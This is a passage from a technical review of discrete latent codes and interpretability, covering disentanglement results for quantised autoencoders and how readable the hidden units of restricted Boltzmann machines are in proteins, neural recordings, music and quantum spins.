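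Quantisation seems to account for part of the improvement. Without weight decay, QLAE scored 0.63, far above the plain autoencoder. Weight decay alone can't explain the gain, because Hsu and colleagues also tried several strengths of it on the plain autoencoder and reported the best result. But 0.63 is only slightly above the β-VAE's 0.59, and the scores of discrete and continuous models come from different estimators. Only quantisation and weight decay together give a clear lead over the continuous models.

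Discreteness also can't explain the differences among the quantised models, whose scores range from 0.58 to 0.76. Weight decay added 0.13 to QLAE and 0.11 to the VQ-VAE. Separate codebooks added 0.08 on average but nothing on Shapes3D.

Whether single numbers work better than whole vectors is harder to judge from this table, because the VQ-VAE has longer entries than QLAE, more of them, and one codebook for all variables. The fairest comparison is with the QLAE that also shares a codebook, and their averages are practically the same, at 0.68 and 0.69. Hsu and colleagues say the VQ-VAE comes close only because they scored it by its code numbers rather than its vectors. That seems the right choice for judging readability, since a person would also read the numbers. On DCI disentanglement, however, QLAE's single numbers scored higher, at 0.52 against 0.43.

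Hsu and colleagues also added quantisation to a version of InfoGAN. Average modularity rose from 0.50 to 0.63 with both quantisation and weight decay, and to 0.61 with quantisation alone, so quantisation accounts for nearly all of the gain here. These models reconstructed images much less accurately than the autoencoders did.

The researchers say they "do not understand why our method performs as well as it does". They also worry that they may have fitted the method to the benchmarks. The factors in all four collections take a limited number of values and the images contain almost no noise, as the model assumes. The researchers call for tests with continuous factors.

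### One shared set of values

Baykal and colleagues object to giving every variable a codebook of the same size. A factor with four values leaves most of a large codebook unused, and a small codebook may have too few values for a factor with 40. Their model, FactorQVAE, has a single codebook of 64 numbers that all the latent variables share. It picks a value at random, with values nearer the encoder's output more likely, and uses the Gumbel-softmax to make this step trainable. It also penalises dependence between latent variables, as FactorVAE does.

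The shared codebook worked partly as hoped. On Isaac3D, the variables for lighting direction, which has six values, used more of the 64 numbers than the variable for wall colour, which has four. The variables for the two factors used mostly different numbers.

Comparing four of their models separates the effect of quantisation from the effect of the penalty. The scores are for modularity:

| Model | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
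|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE: continuous, no dependence penalty | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| FactorVAE: continuous, with penalty | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| QVAE: quantised, no penalty | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| FactorQVAE: quantised, with penalty | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Baykal and colleagues conclude that quantisation has the biggest positive effect. But by this measure, quantisation alone made little difference on Isaac3D and lowered the score on MPI3D. The combination did well on the two computer-generated collections, as did the categorical models of Friede and colleagues. FactorQVAE also had the best DCI disentanglement score on MPI3D, at 0.46 against 0.36 for the β-VAE. The paper gives only one score per model, so it is hard to know which of the smaller differences would hold with a different random seed.

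The paper also compares single numbers with vectors more cleanly, by changing only the length of the codebook entries. On Shapes3D, FactorQVAE's modularity fell from 0.84 with single numbers to 0.59 with vectors of length 8 and 0.51 with vectors of length 16. All three versions are discrete and have 64 codes. Baykal and colleagues suggest that longer entries can carry more information, so training favors reconstruction over separating the factors.

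The variables were not fully controllable, even with high modularity. When the researchers swapped a floor-colour variable between two images, the exact colour did not always carry over. Some floor colours never appeared when they ran a variable through its whole range. They conclude that a variable's effect can depend on the rest of the image even if it represents a single factor.

### What happened when others trained QLAE

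Baykal and colleagues trained QLAE too, using their own network architecture and 16 values per variable. Another set of results comes from Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, which has the same first author as the original paper but uses different networks. QLAE's modularity was lower in both:

| Source | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
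| *Tripod* | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Baykal and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.31 | – | 0.52 |

The drop on Shapes3D from 0.95 to 0.71 may be due to a lack of weight decay. Baykal and colleagues do not list it among their settings for QLAE, and the original model scored 0.69 on Shapes3D without it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the original model still reached 0.51 on MPI3D and 0.66 on Isaac3D without weight decay.

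A stricter standard of reconstruction may partly explain the results in *Tripod*. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues accepted only models whose reconstruction errors on Shapes3D were too small to see. The original QLAE would have failed this test because its squared error was about three times the limit. It may have achieved some of its modularity by reconstructing images less accurately.

The advantage over continuous models shrank as well. In the original paper, QLAE's average modularity was 0.17 above that of the best continuous model. In *Tripod*, it was 0.06 above that of the β-TCVAE, the only continuous model in that comparison. In Baykal and colleagues' results, QLAE scored higher than every continuous model on Shapes3D but lower than FactorVAE on the other two collections.

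The results are more favourable under DCI. Baykal and colleagues' replication of QLAE scored 0.91 for disentanglement on Shapes3D, higher than the 0.81 in the original paper, and no continuous model scored higher than QLAE on any of the three collections. Whether the replication succeeded therefore depends on the metric. The safest conclusion is that quantisation often helps on simple rendered scenes, but a score like 0.95 applies to one combination of architecture, training settings and metric, and is a poor guide to what another team will get.

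### Tripod and the number of values

Tripod combines quantisation with two other inductive biases. It fixes 12 evenly spaced values for each latent variable, so it needs no codebook losses. One penalty discourages dependence between the variables, and a second discourages decoders in which one variable changes the effect of another.

To see how the decoder penalty works, take a pixel whose brightness is $z_1+z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by 1 always adds 1, whatever $z_2$ is. If the brightness is $z_1z_2$, the effect of $z_1$ depends on $z_2$. The mixed second derivative, $H_{12}=\partial^2 x/\partial z_1\partial z_2$, detects the difference: it is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. An earlier method penalised the squares of such derivatives, but an autoencoder can evade this. If the encoder makes both latent variables ten times as large and the decoder compensates, the images stay the same while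 the mixed derivative becomes 100 times smaller. Tripod closes this loophole by using a ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_{j\ne l}(H_{jl}\,\sigma_j\sigma_l)^2}{\sum_{j,l}(H_{jl}\,\sigma_j\sigma_l)^2},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of latent variable $j$. Rescaling the variables no longer changes the result.

This penalty addresses one of the assumptions behind naming codes, that a code's name stays correct whatever the other codes are. Real factors satisfy this assumption only roughly. For example, when an object turns red, a pixel turns red with it only if the object's shape covers that pixel.

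Tripod's average modularity was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for QLAE. Combining older versions of the same three ideas also gave only 0.68, so Tripod's changes to them mattered. Without the decoder penalty the score fell to 0.70, and without the dependence penalty it fell to 0.73. These scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the saved model with the highest modularity from each training run, and choosing it requires knowing the true factors.

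The most informative change was to use 144 values per variable instead of 12. Modularity dropped to 0.56, below the 0.62 of the continuous β-TCVAE. The researchers kept the penalty strengths they had chosen for 12 values, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. But a variable with 144 values is just as discrete as one with 12, so the benefit seems to come from having few values. Baykal and colleagues' results also suggest this, although they describe their models as resistant to the number of values. The modularity of QVAE on Shapes3D fell from 0.75 with 32 shared values to 0.69 with 64 and 0.51 with 128.

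It remains unclear how to choose the number of values without labels. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues suggest starting with too few and adding more until reconstruction stops improving, but they haven't tested this.

The value of each latent variable may not need to be a single number. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) uses a shared codebook of vectors, as in a VQ-VAE, but gives each latent variable a fixed random vector as a tag. The model combines each value with its tag by circular convolution, a kind of multiplication for vectors, and adds the results into one long vector. Undoing the convolution with a variable's tag returns a noisy copy of its value, which a small network cleans up before quantisation. Across four image datasets, the model had the best average on five of the six InfoMEC and DCI scores, with gains of roughly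 5–10% on the main ones. The tags could be serving the same purpose as separate codebooks, since they give the model a built-in way to tell its variables apart.

### Scenes with several objects

QLAE and its successors describe an image with a fixed set of latent variables, which suits pictures of one object. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, extend factor-level codes to scenes with several objects. Their model, NLoTM, divides a scene into objects and then divides the description of each object into blocks. Each block has its own codebook, which all the objects share. If training goes well, one block encodes colour for every object and another encodes shape.

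Separate codebooks keep the number of codes manageable. One of the test collections has 3 shapes, 137 colours and 2 materials. With a single code per object, the codebook would need 3 × 137 × 2 = 822 entries even without size and position, while separate codebooks need 3 + 137 + 2 = 142 in total. When Wu and colleagues tried one code per object, the model couldn't reconstruct even simple scenes.

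They tested the codes with an odd-one-out task, in which another network has to find the one object with a property that the others don't share. The network learned the task with some shapes and colours and then faced new ones. In another task, it had to identify the properties of objects in new combinations. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25% on the odd-one-out task:

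| Input to the network | Odd one out | Property comparison |
|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, code numbers | 24.0 | 17.7 |
| VQ-VAE, codebook vectors | 55.6 | 18.8 |
| SysBinder, continuous | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| NLoTM, code numbers | 46.8 | 64.5 |
| NLoTM, codebook vectors | 99.1 | 71.2 |

SysBinder also divides scenes into objects and blocks, but its latent variables are continuous. It did about as well as NLoTM on property comparison, while the VQ-VAE, whose codes describe patches of the image, did very badly. The division into objects and properties therefore mattered much more than discreteness on this task, but discreteness seems to have helped on the odd-one-out task. Wu and colleagues suggest that comparing objects is easier when the same property always has exactly the same vector.

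NLoTM lost much of its advantage when the network received only the numbers of the codes. Wu and colleagues explain that two codes may both stand for blue, and that the network can tell they are related if their vectors are similar, but not from numbers such as 12 and 47. A person reading the numbers can't tell either until they have labelled both codes.

Wu and colleagues also changed one code at a time in an example scene. One block controlled colour without affecting shape or position, though in one case the object disappeared. Another block controlled both position and size, perhaps because closer objects look bigger. The researchers judged these effects by eye and did not calculate modularity.

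### Continuous, correlated and real-world factors

MPI3D contains photographs of a real robot and is the most realistic of the standard collections. In all three papers, QLAE had its lowest modularity on MPI3D. Baykal and colleagues write that neither their model nor earlier ones separate its factors acceptably. They suspect that real scenes mix continuous and discrete factors that depend on one another. Wu and colleagues also list as a limitation that all their latent variables are discrete, although position and pose are continuous.

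Even MPI3D contains every combination of its factors equally often. If the factors are correlated, the dependence penalties in FactorQVAE and Tripod could do harm. Suppose 40% of images show red hearts, 40% blue squares, 10% red squares and 10% blue hearts, so that colour and shape are strongly related. An exclusive-or of colour and shape that is on for red hearts and blue squares is on for 80% of the red images and 80% of the blue ones, so it is independent of colour. A penalty on dependence would therefore be lower for a model that stores colour and the exclusive-or than for one that stores colour and shape. Barin Pacela and colleagues designed Cliff to allow for correlated factors.

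Tests on new combinations of factors have given mixed results. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) trains a model to describe images in discrete messages, then uses the messages to predict the factors in unseen combinations. On Shapes3D, the discrete messages did worse than the latent variables of continuous VAEs. On MPI3D, they did slightly worse for categories such as shape but much better for numerical factors such as the robot arm's position. This is the opposite of what one would expect if discrete codes mainly suited discrete factors.

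## The hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines

Tripod worked better with few values per latent variable than with many. In the classical restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), each hidden unit has only two values, on and off. RBMs date from the 1980s, and physicists and biologists still use them, partly because they are simple enough to analyse mathematically. A hidden unit has one weight for each measurement, so a reader can inspect the weights directly instead of probing a deep decoder. However, many of the best-known recent RBMs have continuous hidden units. These models can show whether hidden units match parts of a system, but they provide little evidence about whether discreteness helps.

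### Energy, probabilities and training

An RBM has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Weights connect every visible unit to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. In the binary version that Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, describes, every unit is 0 or 1, and each joint setting of the visible units $v$ and hidden units $h$ has an energy:

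$$E(v,h)=-\sum_i b_iv_i-\sum_j c_jh_j-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}v_ih_j.$$

The biases $b_i$ and $c_j$ make individual units more or less likely to be on, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between visible unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$. The probability of a setting is $e^{-E(v,h)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, so settings with lower energy are more likely. Two units with a positive weight between them tend to be on together.

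Given the visible units, the hidden units are independent of one another, and each is on with probability

$$P(h_j=1\mid v)=\sigma\Big(c_j+\sum_i w_{ij}v_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If the sum in brackets is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it is 2, the probability is 0.88. The same weights work in the other direction, so the probability that visible unit $i$ is on, given the hidden units, is $\sigma(b_i+\sum_j w_{ij}h_j)$. Turning on hidden unit $j$ therefore adds $w_{ij}$ to the log-odds of visible unit $i$ whatever the other hidden units are, a regularity that a deep decoder lacks. The change in probability, however, depends on the other hidden units. With a weight of 2, the probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if the log-odds were −1, but only from 0.002 to 0.018 if they were −6.

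Training adjusts the parameters to make the data more probable. For one training example or the average of many, the gradient for a weight is

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial w_{ij}}=\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_ih_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The first average is how often both units are on when the visible units hold real data, and the second is how often both are on when the model generates the data. Computing the second average exactly requires summing over all settings of the units, which is infeasible for large models. The standard approximation, contrastive divergence, starts from a training example, samples the hidden units, samples new visible units from the hidden ones, and uses the result in place of a true sample from the model. This procedure does not specifically favor hidden units that match factors of the system.

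### What one hidden unit adds

To get the probability of the data alone, we add up the probabilities of all settings of the hidden units. Since hidden units have no connections to each other, the sum splits into one factor per unit:

$$P(v)=\frac1Z\,e^{\sum_i b_iv_i}\prod_j\Big(1+e^{\,c_j+\sum_i w_{ij}v_i}\Big).$$

In each factor, the 1 is for the unit being off and the exponential is for it being on. Each hidden unit thus adds a term $\log(1+e^{\text{input}})$ to the log-probability of the data, where the input is the unit's bias plus the weights from the visible units that are on. Here are the values for a hidden unit with a bias of −2 and a weight of 2 to each of two visible units:

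| Visible units that are on | Input | Probability that the hidden unit is on | Term added to the log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.12 | 0.127 |
| One | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 | 2.127 |

Turning on the first visible unit raises the term by 0.566, and then turning on the second raises it by a further 1.434. The difference, 0.87, is the coupling that the hidden unit adds between them. Without this coupling, the two increases would be equal. The coupling makes the odds that one visible unit is on $e^{0.87}=2.4$ times as high when the other is on as when it is off.

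If we deleted the hidden unit, added 0.566 to each visible bias and connected the visible units directly with a coupling of 0.87, the distribution over the visible units would be exactly the same. Suppose the visible units record whether two neurons are firing. The neurons may fire together because a third neuron excites both, and the hidden unit could then stand for that third neuron. They may also fire together because one excites the other, with no third neuron involved. An RBM has no connections between visible units, so it needs a hidden unit to model the correlation in either case. A hidden unit in a well-trained RBM therefore need not correspond to any cause in the system.

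### Different hidden layers, same data

The data also don't determine which setting of a hidden unit counts as "on". In the example, we can change the unit's bias to 2 and its weights to −2, and add 2 to both visible biases. The distribution over the visible units stays the same, but the hidden unit is now on with probability 0.88 when both of them are off. An RBM with 100 binary hidden units has $2^{100}$ versions that differ only in such swaps. This matters little if the reader checks the weights, but the meaning of "unit 7 is on" doesn't carry over to another training run.

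The data may not even show whether a hidden variable is discrete. Suppose we replace the binary unit with one that takes any real value and has energy $h^2/2$. Summing over its values adds half the square of its input to the log-probability. With weights of 0.931, it produces a coupling of 0.931 × 0.931 = 0.87. If we also add 0.132 to each visible bias, the two visible units have exactly the same distribution as they did with the binary unit, so no amount of data on them could show whether the hidden variable is binary or continuous.

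With more visible units, the two kinds of hidden unit do differ. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, point out that we can rotate the weights of such Gaussian hidden units into one another without changing the distribution of the data, much as with the latent variables of a Gaussian VAE. A single unit's weights then have no meaning of their own. Binary units generally avoid this problem because their nonlinear response removes the freedom to rotate. Continuous units with a threshold generally avoid it for the same reason. One example is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose most likely value is zero below its threshold and rises in proportion to the input above it.

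### Couplings among three or more units

If we connect the hidden unit in the example to a third visible unit, also with a weight of 2, each pair of visible units gets a coupling of 0.87, and an extra coupling of −0.41 applies only when all three are on. In general, a binary hidden unit can add couplings among every group of visible units that it connects to.

di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, studied how the size of these couplings depends on the activation function, the rule that relates a hidden unit's input to its value. They compared Gaussian units, binary units, ReLUs and "exponential" units, whose values are counts (0, 1, 2 and so on). Gaussian units produce only pairwise couplings. For binary units and ReLUs with randomly drawn weights, couplings usually get weaker as the number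 of visible units involved goes up.

For exponential units, the average coupling among $s$ visible units is proportional to $\gamma^s$, where $\gamma$ is the average of $e^w$ over the weights, minus 1. Couplings of all orders are equally strong if every weight is 0.69, which makes $\gamma$ 1, and each order is twice as strong as the one before if every weight is 1.10, which makes $\gamma$ 2. Di Sarra and Roudi also generated sets of 500 random RBMs with increasingly spread-out weights. When the spread was small, couplings weakened with order in nearly all of the RBMs. As the spread grew, this share dropped for exponential units but stayed high for binary units and ReLUs. They conclude that strong higher-order couplings are hard to learn except with exponential units. In this respect, binary units are more like ReLUs, which are continuous, than like exponential units, which are also discrete.

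An extreme case of such a coupling links colour, shape and their exclusive-or. Montúfar notes that an RBM with two binary hidden units can't give high probabilities to the four possible combinations of these three values and low probabilities to the four impossible ones. Adding hidden units solves this, but a reader would then have to interpret several units together to find one simple rule.

### Prototypes, intricate mixtures and parts

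How readable the hidden units are depends on how many of them are active at once. Tubiana and Monasson (2017), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, identified three regimes:

- In the *prototypical* regime, each input strongly activates about one hidden unit, whose weights look like a typical example. The units work much like the codes of a clustering algorithm.
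- In the *intricate* regime, each input weakly activates a large share of the units. Together they can be very informative, but the weights of a single unit are hard to interpret.
- In the *compositional* regime, each input strongly activates several units, but only a small share of the total. The weights of each unit describe a part, such as a pen stroke, and different combinations of parts make up different inputs.

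Naming units separately and then combining the names requires the compositional regime. Tubiana and colleagues explain the three regimes by how hidden units influence one another through the visible units they share. A unit with large weights reinforces its own activity, because it turns on visible units that raise its input. Units connected to the same visible units also tend to inhibit each other. If both effects are strong, one unit becomes strongly active and suppresses the others, which gives prototypes. If inhibition dominates, all the units stay weakly active. The compositional regime, in which several units are strongly active together, requires units that reinforce themselves but hardly inhibit each other.

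Sparse weights make this possible. If every hidden unit has sizeable weights to a random 10% of the visible units, two hidden units have only about 1% of the visible units in common. Tubiana and Monasson analysed very large RBMs with random weights and found that when the share of non-zero weights is small, the number of strongly active hidden units is inversely proportional to that share. The thresholds also have to be high enough to keep units that receive only noise inactive. With low thresholds and too many hidden units, the model is in the intricate regime.

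Tubiana and Monasson then trained an RBM with 400 ReLUs on images of handwritten digits. The weights became sparse without any penalty, with about 10% of them clearly different from zero, and most units looked like short strokes. A generated digit combined about 20 strongly active strokes, while about 240 units were silent. These hidden units were continuous, but the paper mentions that numerical studies with binary units showed "no qualitative change". The regimes therefore seem to depend more on the weights and thresholds than on whether the units are discrete.

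Binary units don't guarantee that a model learns parts either. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization* that ordinary binary RBMs often learn features that cover the whole image. When they trained one on photographs of faces, it was hard to see how its features would make up a face. They then kept the units binary and penalized negative weights, so that hidden units can add to an image but not cancel what others have added. The penalty makes the units compete to explain each pixel, shrinks many weights to zero, and makes the features more local.

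### Lattice proteins

To test whether the parts are real, Tubiana and colleagues used simulated proteins whose interactions they knew. Each of these "lattice proteins" is a chain of 27 amino acids that can fold in 103,406 ways to fill a 3 by 3 by 3 cube. Its energy depends on which amino acids end up next to each other. The researchers generated 36,000 sequences that each fold into one chosen structure with a probability above 99.5%, and trained an RBM on the sequences alone.

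The RBM had 100 continuous hidden units of a flexible type called double ReLU. Depending on parameters learned in training, such a unit can respond almost linearly, respond only above a threshold, or behave nearly like a switch. The training also included a penalty that favours sparse weights. The researchers then counted the hidden units that focused on two or three sites and checked whether those sites were in contact in the folded protein. They did the same for other methods with 100 latent variables each:

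| Method | Two-site features that match contacts | Three-site features that match contacts |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| Sparse principal component analysis | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Sparse autoencoder with noisy inputs | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
| Sparse VAE, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Sparse VAE, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

The structure has 28 contacts among 351 pairs of sites, so a random pair would be a contact only 8% of the time. These results are some of the best evidence that hidden units can correspond to real interactions, but they aren't evidence for discreteness, because all these methods have continuous latent variables. Tubiana and colleagues say principal component analysis and the plain autoencoder did poorly because they have to reconstruct the whole sequence, which leads them to group sites that don't interact. The VAEs were accurate but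 used only about 20 of their latent variables, perhaps because a Gaussian prior doesn't suit sparse weights.

One hidden unit responds to the electric charges at sites 3 and 26, which are in contact. Its inputs form three groups: sequences with a positive charge at site 3 and a negative one at site 26, sequences with the reverse, and the rest. A single on/off unit has only two values, so it could not give each group its own.

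Another unit connects two distant groups of charged sites and reflects the fact that sites 1 and 26 often have the same charge. These sites don't touch in the chosen structure, but they do in a competing one, where their charges would repel each other. This makes the protein less likely to fold into the competing structure. A reader who assumed that every unit marks a contact would wrongly conclude that the sites touch in the chosen structure. The weights reveal a real regularity, but finding its cause requires knowing about the competing structure.

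When the researchers fixed this unit's activity at a high or low value, the RBM generated sequences with the corresponding pattern of charges. These sequences differed from the closest training sequence at about 40% of sites but were still very likely to fold correctly.

The match with contacts depended on the sparsity penalty. Without it, the weights were spread out and the model was in the intricate regime. Strengthening the penalty at first worsened the fit to new sequences only slightly. Many different hidden layers must therefore describe the data about equally well, and the penalty selects one that people can read. Tubiana and colleagues argue that the result still reveals something about the data, since sparsity would have worsened the fit much more if the sequences had clustered around a few prototypes.

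The size of the part each hidden unit captures depends on how many units the machine has. With only one, the unit captured a broad pattern of charges across the protein. With more units, each covered fewer sites. At about 100 units the parts could not get any smaller, and further units mostly duplicated existing ones. The number of strongly active units per sequence levelled off at about 12, not counting duplicates. This limit of 12 seems to come from the data, but what a particular unit represents also depends on how many units the researcher chose.

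### Families of real proteins

In *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (2019), the same three researchers, Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, applied this type of RBM, again with real-valued hidden units, to 20 families of natural proteins. One of the families is the Kunitz domain, a protein module that blocks enzymes called proteases. They trained an RBM with 100 hidden units on 8,062 sequences from this family and interpreted five of the units in detail.

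One unit responds mainly to two sites that are in contact and often have opposite charges. Another indicates whether there is a chemical bridge between sites 11 and 35, as there is in most of the sequences. Many of the sequences without the bridge come from roundworms. Some sequences without it strongly activate a third unit, whose weights suggest that electric charges stabilise the protein instead.

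The fourth unit may distinguish domains that block trypsin-like proteases from those that don't. Its weights are concentrated on the loop that binds to the protease, especially site 12. Several known trypsin inhibitors gave it high inputs, while domains without this function gave it negative or near-zero inputs. Published mutation experiments fit this reading. In one protein, replacing the amino acid at site 12 destroyed the inhibition, and in another, three mutations in the same loop turned a domain that didn't inhibit trypsin into one that did.

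The fifth unit responds to a group of closely related sequences from the protein bikunin. Its pattern may reflect their common ancestry rather than the protein's function. Both kinds of unit are easy to interpret, but a biologist who took the fifth for a functional motif might look for a function that doesn't exist.

The researchers chose the five units for their large and sparse weights, for inputs that split the family into groups, and for agreement with earlier literature. The results therefore show that some units have a plausible biological meaning, but not what share of the 100 do. A stricter test of the fourth unit's interpretation would be to write it down before making new mutations. Several other units also have large weights at the same sites, so the fourth isn't the only one involved in binding.

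Some protein researchers use binary units for readability. *Interpretable Machine Learning of Amino Acid Patterns in Proteins* uses hidden units with the values −1 and +1, and argues that the weights are easier to interpret partly because the number of hidden states is finite. Three such units have only eight joint states to inspect, but 100, the number in the Kunitz model, would have about $10^{30}$. A reader would then have to rely on the weights of separate units, as with continuous ones.

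### Groups of neurons in zebrafish

van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues (2023), in *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics*, used an RBM to look for groups of neurons that tend to fire together, called assemblies. They recorded about 40,000 neurons in each of eight zebrafish larvae and converted the recordings to on/off values. The visible units were therefore binary, but the hidden units were continuous double ReLUs. An assembly consists of the neurons with non-zero weights to the same hidden unit.

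For one fish, they used cross-validation to choose 200 hidden units and a sparsity penalty. They trained the model on 70% of the recording and compared the data it generated with the remaining 30%. The average activity of individual neurons correlated at 0.91 between the two, and the joint activity of pairs at 0.58, after subtracting what the averages alone would predict. The model also reconstructed a typical neuron's activity from the hidden units slightly better (0.24, where 1 is perfect) than a regression on all the other neurons did (0.20).

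The locations of the assemblies are better evidence that the assemblies are meaningful. The model received no information about where the neurons were, yet a typical assembly was connected to only three anatomical regions. The researchers also changed the activity of regions in the model and recorded how other regions responded. The resulting map of connections was similar across fish and correlated well with known anatomical connections.

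However, a good fit doesn't establish that an assembly acts as a unit in the brain. As in the example of two firing neurons, neurons may share an assembly only because one excites another. The simulated changes also tested the model, not a living fish. The researchers consider the model compositional, but about a quarter of its hidden units were active at a typical moment. With 200 units, that is about 50 assemblies, which is a lot for a person to take in.

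### Bach in binary units

In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) tested an RBM whose hidden units really are binary. They hoped to find chords, short phrases or other musical counterparts of the pen strokes in digit models. They converted 56 pieces by J. S. Bach into images with pitch on one axis and time on the other, cut them into two-bar windows, and shifted each window to 12 different pitches. This gave 21,444 images of 13,824 pixels. The RBM had 2,048 hidden units.

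To see what a unit represents, they turned it on with all the others off and calculated how much the probability of each note changed. Most of the visible patterns lasted about as long as a sixteenth note. They found no recognisable chords in any of the units and hardly any typical melodic phrases.

Chords did appear in music that the model generated, including E major and B major triads, so combinations of units may encode them. The researchers generated this music with a rule that adds one pixel at a time, always keeping the pixels with the highest expected values. Ordinary sampling produced noise or a few sparse lines, so it is unclear how much of the musical structure is due to the rule.

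They also tested whether the hidden layer represents a piece similarly when it is transposed, since listeners still recognise a piece when every note moves up a semitone. They compared two pieces and their transposed versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The hidden units for the first piece had an average similarity of 0.231 to those for the same piece shifted by a semitone, and 0.245 to those for the shifted version of the other piece. The input images showed the same tendency, so the hidden units seem to reflect which exact notes two pieces share. Each weight belongs to a fixed pitch, so a chord moved up a semitone involves a different set of weights.

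The study shows that binary units can be as hard to read as continuous ones, but it doesn't show whether they are harder. Kobayashi and Watanabe didn't train a continuous version on the same music, and they trained without a sparsity penalty like the one in the protein models.

### Removing units from models of quantum spins

Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026), in *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, tested hidden units by removing them. They studied rings of quantum spins with antiferromagnetic order, meaning that neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. Their RBM gives a number to each arrangement of the spins. Training, which uses no data, adjusts the weights until these numbers describe the ring's lowest-energy state.

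The hidden units have the values −1 and +1, but the researchers sum them out analytically, so each unit contributes a factor

$$2\cosh\Big(b_j+\sum_i W_{ji}\sigma_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the direction of spin $i$. The hyperbolic cosine is the same for an input and its negative, so reversing the sign of a unit's bias and all its weights changes nothing. Mummaneni and Sajjan therefore ignored the sign when they scored how closely each unit's weights alternated between neighbouring spins.

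In a ring of four spins with eight hidden units, one unit's weights correlated at 0.735 with a perfectly alternating pattern. Removing that unit changed the energy by more than 50% and destroyed the antiferromagnetic order. The unit was necessary for the order but not sufficient, because the order didn't appear when the researchers kept it and removed all the others. No other unit produced the order alone either.

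They then trained 280 models on rings of 8 to 20 spins, and 279 came within 0.1% of the correct energy. They called a unit important if removing it changed the energy or the correlations between spins by more than 30%. The share of important units fell as the rings grew, but with a cut-off of 10% nearly all units would count as important. The important units didn't work well on their own. For the number of hidden units that gave the best result at each ring size, keeping only the important ones led to energy errors of 28% for 8 spins, 49% for 12, 2.4% for 16 and 114% for 20. Removing units one at a time therefore doesn't show which group of units is enough to give the correct energy.

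Although the units are formally binary, the calculation always sums over both values, so no unit is set to on or off when someone uses the model. The experiments provide evidence about the weights, but very little about whether people can read binary codes.

### Confining a label to chosen units

Researchers who know a label in advance can use it in training. *Computational design of novel Cas9 PAM-interacting domains* trains an RBM on natural variants of Cas9, a protein used in gene editing, with information about which short DNA sequences each variant recognises. This information improved the RBM's ability to classify variants by the DNA they recognise and to generate high-quality protein sequences. But better classification doesn't show that one could read the label from any single hidden unit.

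Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2023), in *Disentangling Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without Adversaries*, give a method for concentrating the label in a few chosen units. Let $u$ be a label, such as 1 for a smiling face and 0 for any other. They first measure how the label varies together with each visible unit:

$$q_i=\langle u\,v_i\rangle-\langle u\rangle\langle v_i\rangle.$$

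During training, they then require $\sum_i w_{ij}q_i=0$ for every hidden unit except the chosen ones. This sum is the covariance between the label and the unit's input. If $q$ is (0.2, 0.1), weights of 1 and −2 satisfy the requirement, because 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but weights of 1 and 1 don't. A linear predictor then can't get any information about the label from the constrained units' inputs, so the model has to use the chosen units to represent the label. Changing those units changes the labelled property in the generated data. The researchers applied the method to faces, handwritten digits, a model of magnetism and protein families, and showed how to calculate the loss in fit caused by the constraint.

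The requirement doesn't block nonlinear relations. Suppose the two visible units are colour and shape, with all combinations equally common, and the label is their exclusive-or. The label has no covariance with either visible unit, so $q$ is (0, 0) and any weights are allowed. A hidden unit with weights of 2 and −2 and no bias receives an input of 0 when the two visible units are equal and 2 or −2 when they differ, so its input determines the label. A second, stricter requirement in the same paper also covers relations that involve pairs of visible units. Both requirements apply to the weights, so they work the same way for binary and continuous hidden units.

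## Codebooks in a game-playing agent's world model

The weights of an RBM's hidden unit show which measurements it responds to. A code in a deep network has no such weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it represents. Eaton and colleagues tried to do this for the codes in IRIS, an agent that learns to play video games. Everything the agent sees of a game passes through a codebook, so someone who could interpret the codes would know what information the agent has when it chooses an action.

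### How IRIS represents a game

IRIS is a game-playing agent that uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Learning this way can take months of play. A world model shortens that time by giving the agent a learned simulator to practise in. The simulator predicts what the game will show after each action and what reward will follow. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) reports that IRIS outperformed human players on ten of 26 Atari games after training with the equivalent of two hours of play on each.

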